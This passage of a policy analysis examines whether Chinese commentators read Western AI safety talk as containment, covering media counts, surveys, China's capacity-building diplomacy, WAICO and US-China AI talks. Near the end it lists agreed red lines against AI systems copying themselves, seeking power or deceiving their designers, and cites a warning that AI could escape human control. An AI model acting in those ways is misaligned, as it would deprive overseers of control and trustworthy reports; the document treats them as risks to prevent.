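The scholar Jiang Yuhao was less polite, but he didn't complain of containment either. He evidently saw the American rebranding as hype. In the policy journal Cultural Aspect, he argued that a new name would not solve AI's economic problems. Companies had spent enormous sums, he wrote, but productivity had risen mainly in the technology sector, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. He also thought that AI could still do only repetitive work that people can spell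 out as rules, a view that was badly out of date by October 2026.

The accord drew a calmer reaction than Amodei's essay, though both were about safety and came out within three weeks of each other. Amodei had asked for tighter limits on China, while the accord put obligations on American companies. The summit truce may explain some of the official calm, but it didn't stop the foreign ministry in November from attacking the remote-access rule, which neither government had linked to AI safety. Chinese officials, at least, seem to pay more attention to what Washington restricts than to whether it gives safety as the reason.

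## How common the suspicion is in Chinese commentary

Chinese articles that treat Western AI safety talk as a way to hold China back are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell how typical they are. The best attempt at a count is by Calvin Duff, who collected mainland coverage of four Western essays during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. He found little open hostility, but he wasn't counting suspicion specifically, and he published in May 2026, four months before the dispute over Amodei's call for a slowdown.

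### Duff's 61 sources

All four essays in AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) predict superintelligent AI within a few years, and competition between the United States and China is a central theme of each.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should stay dominant through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 |
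| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario in which the two countries race to superintelligence | Over 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Amodei | Powerful AI brings several dangers, including AI-enabled dictatorship | Over 20 |

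By Chinese standards, this commentary reached a specialist audience. Most of the 61 sources drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six drew more. Duff estimated that total readership was probably over a million for "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. On Zhihu, threads about "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000.

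Technology and finance outlets did most of the reporting. The Paper, a state media outlet, ran pieces on "AI 2027" and on Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". Duff found no other state-affiliated coverage, so his sample includes little from the newspapers that voice the suspicion most loudly.

He classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. Some of these were still warm in tone. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant" the day after his essay came out, although the essay named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

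### What the 85 per cent supports

Eighty-five per cent of 61 is 52 sources. If they were a random sample, the standard error would be √(0.85 × 0.15 / 61), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval would run from about 74 to 92 per cent. (It is lopsided because a share can't exceed 100 per cent.)

The 61 sources weren't a random sample, because no complete list of Chinese writing on these essays exists. Anything that authors or censors had already deleted couldn't be collected. The sources also aren't 61 independent judgements, because Chinese sites republish and copy one another. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study of nine Chinese items from April 2025, notes that several gave the report's length as 76 pages when it is 71. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for these problems, so we can't conclude that about 85 per cent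 of Chinese commentary is neutral.

The figure does support the more modest claim that widely read Chinese outlets reported essays partly hostile to Beijing, and that most didn't call them a plot. Only nine of the 61 took any position, and some of those may have agreed with the essay. Even if all nine had alleged containment, that would be 15 per cent of the sample.

Another problem is that technology sites mostly publish summaries, which seldom take a position. An American site's summaries of Chinese policy papers might also be mostly neutral, whatever its editors thought of Beijing. Without such a comparison, it's hard to say whether 85 per cent is high.

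### What the editors cut

Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the two countries, usually in passing. The share was 60 per cent among sources on "AI 2027" and 18 per cent among those on "The Adolescence of Technology". These percentages fit about 12 of 20 sources and 4 of 22, which would leave about 10 of the 19 on the other two essays. The numbers are small, but the gap is unlikely to be chance. One likely reason is that a race with China is central to the story in "AI 2027", so it is harder for an editor to cut than a few paragraphs of Amodei's essay.

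Some Chinese translations and summaries omitted or softened references to China. AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" without any of the events involving China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party with "large state entities". Duff thinks individual writers and editors most likely made these changes themselves, because the originals remain freely accessible in China and some sources discuss the country directly. He adds that their readers may care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

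The cuts lower the measured rate of suspicion regardless of writers' attitudes. Suppose that half of all Chinese writers would call an essay an attempt at containment whenever they discussed the rivalry in it, and that nobody would mention containment otherwise. Since 18 per cent of sources on Amodei's essay mention the rivalry, a researcher would find suspicion in 9 per cent of them. The same attitudes would produce a rate of 30 per cent for "AI 2027".

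About 26 of Duff's sources mentioned the rivalry. The nine that took a position could all be among those 26, making up about 35 per cent of them, or none could be. His results therefore show neither that readers lack the suspicion nor that the cuts conceal it.

A Zhihu thread on "AI 2027" gives some idea of how people respond to the uncut version. It drew 155,480 views and at least 36 answers within days, and many users seem to have read the English original. According to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, complaints of anti-China bias recurred throughout. Two users called the forecast "semi-science fiction" and suspected that its purpose was to influence American policy, which is close to the pretext claim. Others argued about how hard it is to control advanced AI, and one took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo had been right before. The thread can't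 show what percentage of readers share the suspicion, because its users chose to post and the researchers didn't count the comments by type. It does show that the suspicion comes up quickly when the discussion includes the parts about China.

### What surveys add

Most Chinese people seem to believe that the United States wants to contain their country. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University surveyed 2,000 people online in July and September 2025 for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). About 79 per cent agreed that Washington was trying to contain China's development and rise, while 13 per cent thought it wanted healthy competition and 15 per cent thought it wanted to cooperate. The shares add up to more than 100, so people could evidently pick more than one answer. CISS reported the same belief in its 2024 survey.

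The 79 per cent figure comes from a question about American strategy in general, so it does not show how many people distrust AI safety talk. Someone can believe that Washington wants to contain China and still think that Amodei is sincerely afraid of AI. The figure describes the general views of American strategy that Chinese readers bring to a Western safety proposal.

About 44 per cent of respondents rated a technological blockade as a high or very high threat to China, and 30 per cent gave that rating to general or superintelligent AI getting out of control. It will therefore be hard to win support for a proposal that reduces the risk of losing control of AI but adds to the threat of a blockade, though 30 per cent is a large share for a danger that hasn't happened yet.

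An experiment in the survey bears on Duff's missing paragraphs. CISS gave some respondents news reports about trade before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. The average rating was 41 among those who read nothing, 35 after negative reports, 48 after positive ones and 50 after neutral ones. Neutral reports raised the score slightly more than positive ones, which is a reason for some caution about the exact numbers. But if a single article can shift opinion that much, editors who cut the attacks on the Communist Party may be making their readers less suspicious, as well as making the suspicion harder to measure.

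American-run surveys also find distrust mixed with interest in cooperation. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that 73 per cent of the Chinese public regarded the United States as a threat to national security. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports that respondents to the same survey nevertheless thought China could potentially cooperate with it.

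Survey questions about AI itself are rarer. Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 60.7 per cent thought it would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, according to a fuller account of the survey. These students are among the most likely to join China's AI laboratories and ministries, and most of them didn't dismiss safety as an American concern. However, they answered before the quarrels of 2025 and 2026.

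Another version of the *Survey* cites a Chinese poll about the 2023 open letter on pausing AI. In the poll, 27.4 per cent supported a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, while about 91 per cent wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models used in public services. The pollsters didn't ask for reasons, so respondents may have feared that a pause would lock in the American lead, or they may simply like AI and want it to be safe.

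### Which speakers, and when

Whenever an American proposal involves China, most commentary in the Global Times and similar outlets interprets it as containment. In ministry statements, this interpretation is common when the subject is chips or distillation, and milder when the subject is safety. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often it appears in Chinese academic journals, so for scholars there are only collections of examples.

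One such collection, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, covers the days around the May 2026 summit. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views of three scholars and a leading foreign policy think tank. All of them wanted some form of cooperation on AI risks, and none called the risks a pretext. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University attached the most conditions. She said China would not accept being passively absorbed into risk assessments that Washington alone had defined. She also expressed the selective-use claim as a warning against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian technology.

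Cai sounded different when she spoke to Guancha, the nationalist news site. In an article on the website of her Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, she said that three American administrations had all started from the premise that China was their most important strategic competitor in AI. The article describes American pressure as a campaign that began with Huawei. The two statements are compatible, but a researcher who found only one of them would misclassify Cai. Xiao Qian could be misread in the same way. She helped write the CISS survey report and suspects Anthropic's motives, yet argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that cooperation on safety serves both countries.

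Senior scientists and technical bodies are the least likely to read Western AI safety talk as containment. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to improve as fast as capability, and Logogram credits his laboratory with some of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, the month of the Huanqiu commentary, the standards committee TC260 warned that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement and might escape human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes this warning in its list of hopeful statements. The paper's publisher, MIRI, is an American non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI. It was looking for such statements, so its list is as unrepresentative as a list of Global Times editorials would be.

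Engineers' views seem to have changed the most. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* describes WeChat group discussions among leading Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors after Amodei's essay on DeepSeek in early 2025. Many thought Amodei wasn't entirely wrong but had left out important facts and was being small-minded. By September 2026, the comments Zhang collected were furious. She contrasts these technologists, who built their careers in an international field, with political analysts in Beijing who have long looked for coordinated plots against China.

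Zhang also describes a conversation at a conference in Seoul that summer with a Chinese man who had a long career around AI. When Zhang explained Amodei's case for keeping democracies ahead in AI, the man was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else to it. Someone like him may find a hidden commercial motive more believable than a sincere explanation.

The friendly coverage of Amodei in January 2026 can't be compared directly with the abuse in September, because Duff counted mostly technology media, while most of the September attacks that foreigners read came from state media. To tell whether suspicion rose, someone would have to check how AI Era and Wall Street News covered the September essay.

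Timing already mattered to Chinese observers in 2023. Some months after the first big chip controls, a pseudonymous Chinese writer warned English-speaking safety advocates against reading too much into Beijing's new AI rules. The writer imagined a scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that a few Americans wanted a treaty to limit AI while their government was doing its best to cripple China's industry. The Americans in this story are sincere and even promise not to widen the gap, but China wants to win, and stopping while behind would mean losing. This version of the lock-in claim does not depend on a hidden American motive. It is one person's guess about what officials think, and readers complained that it came with almost no evidence. The writer's own colleagues had not dismissed the risk from AI. They found it interesting and said they might work on it if the pay were good, but they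 went back to their jobs.

The best evidence that Chinese attitudes follow American actions is a survey taken around a trade deal. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 1,002 people that was under way when the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on 12 May 2025. The share who called the United States a friend of China rose from 13 per cent before the announcement to 20 per cent after it, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 per cent. The pollsters reached different people before and after, and they didn't ask about AI. Still, general distrust can evidently fall as well as rise.

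### A better count

A proper study could borrow from Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, who compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages. They went through each line by line, and found at least moderate overlap on every kind of risk they tracked except privacy. They weren't looking for suspicion, and by design they left out think-tank reports, where a good deal of it appears. To measure suspicion, a team would need to do the following:

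1. **Sample by type of outlet.** The team would list state newspapers, ministry statements, academic journals, technology media and forums, and draw articles at random from each. It should report each type separately, because an average would mostly reflect how many articles of each type it happened to include.
2. **Code the pretext, selective-use and lock-in claims separately.** It should also record whether the writer accepts the risk and whether the article mentions the rivalry at all. Hu Xijin, for example, believed both that Amodei's fear was sincere and that he wanted to cage Chinese AI. A single label for "suspicious" would lose half of that.
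3. **Work in Chinese, with two coders.** They would need a rule for *anquan*, which the China Media Project blames for some of the apparent agreement between Chinese and Western views of safety.
4. **Compare the same outlets before and after key dates.** Good candidates are the chip controls of October 2022, Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 and the remote-access rule that November. September would be messy, because the distillation accusations came out days before the essay.

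The two coders should work independently, and raw agreement between them would overstate their reliability. If each marked 85 per cent of articles as neutral at random, they would agree about 75 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for chance agreement. Agreement on 90 per cent of articles would give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.6, which is only moderately good. Siddiqui and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate such a score.

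The sample would also have to be much larger than Duff's. For each type of outlet, a team would need about 140 articles from before the event and 140 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 35 per cent in the share of articles expressing suspicion.

### Censorship and private opinion

Even a perfect count of articles would measure only what people publish, which censorship distorts. A Chinese writer can safely accuse Anthropic of plotting against China but takes a risk by quoting what Amodei says about the Communist Party. Censorship therefore probably makes suspicion look too common in political commentary, where agreeing with an American chip ban would be unwise, and too rare in the technology media, which leave out the passages most likely to provoke it.

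Wang describes how the authorities punished Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had warned about surveillance and a national internet identity system, by deleting her posts and suspending her account. Criticising the Chinese government is much more dangerous than criticising Anthropic, but writers who see such cases learn to be careful in general. A researcher could catch some deletions by saving articles on the day they appear and checking later which have gone.

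Private messages aren't a fully reliable source either, because they can be censored. The Carnegie Endowment describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, which vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. The engineers' groups that Geopolitechs followed are also on WeChat.

Pollsters could partly correct for people hiding their views by using a list experiment. They would show one group of respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. A second group would see the same four plus a fifth, such as "American scientists who warn about AI are sincere." If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, that would imply that about 40 per cent agree with the fifth, though no individual would have revealed an opinion on it. Comparing this estimate with the answers of a third group asked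 directly would show how many people hide their view, which in China may well be that they trust the American scientists.

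## Why China ties safety cooperation to capacity building and access

Chinese diplomats usually bring up *capacity building* when they discuss AI safety. The term means helping countries with less technology gain the skills, infrastructure and models to use AI. In May 2025 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, called it "a cornerstone of global AI governance" in remarks published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Chinese officials treat capacity building and safety as one subject for reasons of fairness, though capacity building can seem off topic to Western officials who think of AI governance as preventing disasters.

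### The fairness argument

Chinese officials rarely set the whole argument out in order, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Every country has a right to develop, and development increasingly depends on AI.
2. Rules meant to reduce risk cost latecomers more than they cost the countries already ahead.
3. Such rules are therefore fair only if the countries with the technology also share it.
4. Washington breaks this bargain when it asks others to accept safety rules and withholds chips from them.

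China's formal position at the UN is that development is a fundamental human right in the digital era and that a few developed countries must not dictate the rules for AI, according to a Chinese research institute's analysis summarised in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

Compliance costs illustrate the second step most clearly. Suppose every company must buy a $2 million safety certificate before it sells a model. A company with $20 billion in sales would hardly notice the cost, but a Nairobi start-up with $4 million in sales would spend half its revenue on the certificate. The rule would be much fairer if a richer country paid for the tests or trained Kenyan testers.

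The argument is weaker for limits on frontier AI. A cap on the largest training runs would restrain American and Chinese labs but not a Kenyan company today, because nobody in Kenya trains models of that size. A cap could still hurt latecomers if it stayed in place until they caught up, which is the lock-in claim again. But poor countries have weaker hospitals and would suffer badly from an epidemic started with AI's help, so they have reason to want some limits even if nobody shares technology with them.

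Two older agreements contain a similar bargain. Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for it. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether rich countries provide money and technology.

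Chinese officials don't usually invoke either treaty when they talk about AI, but they have made the same argument about technology in general. In 2021 China won a UN resolution on the peaceful uses of technology that included a complaint about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries. Most Western governments voted against it. The Chinese government repeated the complaint in its 2025 white paper on arms control.

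Neither treaty is a close match for AI. A nuclear power can help another country build a reactor while keeping its warhead designs secret, but an AI model's useful and dangerous abilities often come in the same file. The climate bargain works because every country's emissions add to the harm, so developing countries can offer to limit theirs in return for money. Zambia can't make a similar offer on AI because it isn't able to train a dangerous frontier model, though it can offer its vote at the UN and a market for other countries' products.

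China asks the United States for chips as a latecomer, but it also offers models to poorer countries as a leader. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks China's claim to belong to the developing world is increasingly strained. The fairness argument is much stronger for a Kenyan hospital that wants a good model than for Alibaba when it wants the best Nvidia chips.

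### At the United Nations

China's first big success with the argument came on 1 July 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. In it, governments urge one another to cooperate through training, joint research and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", and call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

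Both sides could accept that wording. An American company or government can refuse a transfer by not agreeing to the terms, and a Chinese diplomat can cite the word "non-discriminatory" when objecting to the chip controls. More than 140 countries sponsored the text, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The South Centre (2024), a think tank that belongs to developing countries, described the text's aims as capacity building together with AI that is ethical, equitable and beneficial to all. Its member governments evidently see access and safety as compatible.

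Fu said he was "very appreciative of the positive role that the U.S. has played", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also strongly criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and the US adopted the investment rule about four months later anyway.

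That September, at a UN meeting that China hosted with Zambia, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. It contains five "visions" and ten actions, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The visions cover digital infrastructure, industry, education, data and safety. The actions include a promise to hold ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. Wang linked the plan to the United States, without naming it, by saying that AI should not be a tool for maintaining hegemony (Global Times' *China announces AI capacity-building action plan* (2024)).

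Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia launched at the UN in December 2024. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reported that representatives of more than 80 other countries came to the first meeting, including the United States, Britain and France. Attending didn't make them members. Lingua Sinica warns that "friendship" in Chinese diplomacy usually implies that the friends will accommodate China's core interests. That is a fair warning about the term, but Western diplomats seem to have attended the meeting without making any such accommodation.

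Premier Li Qiang presented a broader plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI an "international public good that benefits humanity", which suggests that withholding it would be wrong. In it, the Chinese government promises to help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" and asks for a "widely recognized safety governance framework". Two months later, the government added an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative on using AI for economic and social development.

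At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, China's representative, Jia Guide, returned to the same theme. He called China an "advocate, promoter and pioneer" in capacity building and hoped that all parties would help bridge the AI divides, Chen reported, citing Xinhua. In these remarks, he did not threaten to withhold cooperation on safety or demand chips.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

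Xi Jinping came closer to linking the two subjects when he opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. In the same passage, he said countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Fortune (2026) reported this remark alongside the American-led restrictions that have cut China off from some of the most advanced technology.

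Xi brought up capacity building later, when discussing global governance. He said countries must help the Global South bridge the AI divide and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". The phrase suggests a comparison with the industrial revolution that listeners from former colonies would have understood without explanation, since the countries that industrialised first went on to rule much of the world.

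Xi combined safety, objections to American restrictions and help for poorer countries in one programme, but he didn't make any of them a condition for the others. He never said that China would refuse to work on loss of control until Washington sold it chips. The fourth step of the fairness argument is therefore a complaint in his speech, and reading it as a bargaining position means adding a condition he didn't state.

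### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, Fudan University, 2026).

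WAICO has modest powers. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's first priority is capacity building through training, joint research and policy exchanges, followed by matching countries that need AI with suppliers and supporting the UN's work. Members also promise to reduce risks and promote safe AI, but this design gives WAICO no power to inspect a laboratory or limit a training run.

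The research institute in PolicyCN's summary says WAICO will also coordinate rules on classifying the risks of large models and have a dedicated fund for training and computing in developing countries. The summary dates the American AI action plan a year late and wrongly credits it with controls on model weights that Biden's officials had written, so its details about WAICO need confirmation from the organization itself.

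SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's land and people. Their share of the world's population is nearer 40 per cent by ordinary figures, and more than two fifths of those people live in China. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Ethiopia and Russia. No country from the G7 or the European Union was among the first 37, and India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico hadn't signed either. Thailand wasn't on the list, though its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference.

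By November the number had reached 38. On 9 November Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said China had been the first to ratify the agreement and would push to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. At the start of December 2026, WAICO had a headquarters city and many members but had done little.

### What China has delivered

Chinese officials have announced far more than they have reported delivering. CGTN's *China pledges support for AI development and global cooperation* (2024) reported that the first capacity-building seminar opened in Shanghai in September 2024. In his July 2026 speech, Xi promised 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 a year for well over 100 developing countries, or fewer than ten each. Ten trained officials could make a real difference to a small country's regulator, but they wouldn't give the country an AI industry.

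Xi also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. He didn't say how much funding any of these would get. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development, according to Caixin Global (2026). A large Chinese contribution would be a good sign that China is sincere, because it wouldn't control how the UN spent the money.

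The biggest Chinese contribution so far comes from companies. Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads, according to a South China Morning Post figure in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Downloads overstate the number of users, since one engineer may download a model many times. Still, the models have provided more access than any UN resolution, because anyone may run them without asking Beijing or paying Alibaba.

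Running the best of these models takes expensive hardware, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need ten of them just to hold the model. Smaller Qwen models run on an ordinary laptop, but they are much weaker.

Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, all founding members of WAICO, are on the November 2026 list of countries where companies need American licences for advanced chips. Officials there can now see from their own countries' situation what Beijing means by unequal access, whatever they think of its motives.

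The supply of open Chinese models may not last. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, notes that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, couldn't tell whether officials were worried about safety or about losing know-how. Kendra Schaefer, also writing there, says frontier models cost so much to train that Chinese companies will also be tempted to close them and charge for access. If Beijing does restrict the weights for security reasons, it will be limiting access on the same grounds it objects to when Washington does so.

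### Fairness and votes

There are good reasons to think the fairness argument is sincere, or at least that many developing countries would make it without China. They were demanding technology transfer at the UN in the 1970s, when China was very poor. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power (Caixin Global). Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Hun Manet's specific request is stronger evidence than the praise, since guests tend to be polite about their host's new organisation.

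Other observers see WAICO as a campaign for influence. Veronika Blablová of the Slovak think tank CEIAS writes in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that it may do less to shape principles than to give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions" and open markets for Chinese AI. So far, she writes, it looks like a collection of projects that China was already running with individual countries. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 expects members to adopt Chinese ideas about state control of information and promote them in more powerful bodies.

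Schaefer calls WAICO a counterweight to Western-led groups and a way of moving the Global South onto Chinese technology. She finds the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found such organisations, which haven't been very successful, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes in it. A Chinese official privately told Chatham House's author that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly with Global South countries.

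China can sincerely want to help developing countries and also want their votes. Rich countries have often given aid to win friends, and the clinics they built still treated patients. It matters more whether the help depends on political loyalty, and the early signs on this are fairly good for China. Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general, and several of his regional centres would serve countries that haven't joined WAICO. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Western-led network of safety institutes.

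The campaign has done little to isolate the American controls. More than 140 countries sponsored a 2024 resolution that did not directly address chips, and the United States supported it. WAICO, which Beijing leads, has 38 members. Many governments apparently share the complaint about unequal access but don't want to take China's side against Washington. Some may also find American policy unreliable. Blablová mentions a short-lived licensing requirement for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and thinks such changes make China look like the steadier partner.

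### Does the linkage delay agreement on severe risks?

Adding a second issue to a negotiation can save a deal or prevent one. Suppose a joint ban on using AI to design pathogens is worth 10 points each to Beijing and Washington. If Beijing also asks for American help with training centres in Africa, and Washington loses 2 points by giving it, both still gain. If Beijing instead asks for chips, and Washington counts supplying them as a 15-point loss, Washington refuses the whole package, including the ban. The effect of China tying safety cooperation to other issues therefore depends on what it asks for, and the requests in its official documents range from weather warnings to an end to export controls.

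The demand to include every country could also delay agreement on safety rules. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" with all countries under the UN, and MIRI quotes the speech as an encouraging sign. But only a few countries have companies that could build the most dangerous models, and a rule that nearly 200 governments must accept will usually take a long time to agree and end up weak. A UN process would therefore suit someone who wanted to avoid limits on Chinese labs.

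Beijing has so far not made access a condition for discussing severe AI risks. It signed the Bletchley Declaration a few weeks after new American chip curbs. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In September 2026 China agreed to an incident channel with Washington. The chip controls were in force each time. These were small commitments, and China might demand more in return for a limit on training.

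The wish to export AI may make Chinese companies more careful. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that Beijing used to treat the safety of its large models as a distant problem, but is paying more attention now that they are near the frontier and it wants foreigners to adopt them. Blablová hopes that WAICO could encourage stricter testing of Chinese models. Caixin Global reported that Guterres called in Shanghai for common standards on testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. The research institute in PolicyCN's summary says China and the United States can still cooperate on some subjects, including models that could help build biological weapons.

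Some kinds of access would add to the danger. A weather-warning system or a course for regulators gives nobody a weapon, but downloadable weights for a model as strong as Kimi K3 are riskier because nobody can take them back. China could instead offer poorer countries supervised use of such a model over the internet, but then it could also cut them off, and they would depend on Beijing instead of Washington.

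WAICO is also a poor place to negotiate agreements on severe risks, at least with its present members. China is the only member with companies near the frontier, so a limit on frontier training agreed there would restrain Chinese labs but not American ones. Beijing would have no reason to propose such a limit, and the smaller members couldn't force it to accept one.

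## How the suspicion has shaped official and unofficial talks

The United States hasn't joined WAICO and China isn't in the network of testing institutes, so the two governments have had to discuss severe AI risks directly. They have done so officially since 2024, with one long gap. China complained about American restrictions at the first meeting, but it has never publicly made lifting them a condition for talks. It hasn't agreed to anything that would slow a Chinese lab.

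### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, whom Anthropic later hired, and a State Department envoy led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side.

According to Geopolitechs, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese mostly criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. Many on the American side were dissatisfied, and some complained privately that Beijing had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials and that the two sides never seriously discussed frontier AI. This is the American account, and it is a little unfair, because China's delegation also included officials from its science and industry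 ministries and its internet regulator.

A government might well send diplomats to recite a grievance and give nothing away because it thought safety talk was a trap, or because it saw AI as one more item in its relations with Washington. In Geneva, China complained about the chip controls but did not make their removal a condition for talks, since it came to the meeting with them in force and went on talking afterwards. When Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese side said that the two governments would hold a second round at a suitable time, but they never did.

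Biden and Xi did reach one agreement that year. In Lima on 16 November, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, and less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. So China accepted an American safety proposal only four months after suspending separate nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

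The Lima statement required very little of China. It includes no inspections and doesn't define human control. It also covers only the decision to launch, so a commander could still order a launch because an AI warning system had mistaken a group of satellites for missiles. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says that the Geneva talks produced the agreement. The talks may have helped, but the United States had asked for it before they began.

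### The unofficial talks

Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva talks and the next official session, and the two governments spent most of that time arguing about chips. Eight of those months fell under Biden and twenty under Trump, whose administration Geopolitechs describes as relatively cold towards the idea of such talks.

Experts kept meeting through a Track 2 series on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since October 2019. In a pair of 2020 essays, Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, described the group's early discussions about keeping AI-enabled weapons under human control and putting some targets off limits to them. In 2024 the group published a glossary of AI terms. The glossary is useful because a negotiator who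 forgets how much *anquan* can mean may think he has a deal when he doesn't.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety went further, because its members are mostly scientists who already worry about losing control of AI. At their first meeting, in England in October 2023, they asked governments to require registration of the most capable models. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five "red lines". No AI system should:

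- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- consistently deceive its designers or regulators about its abilities or its likelihood of crossing the other lines

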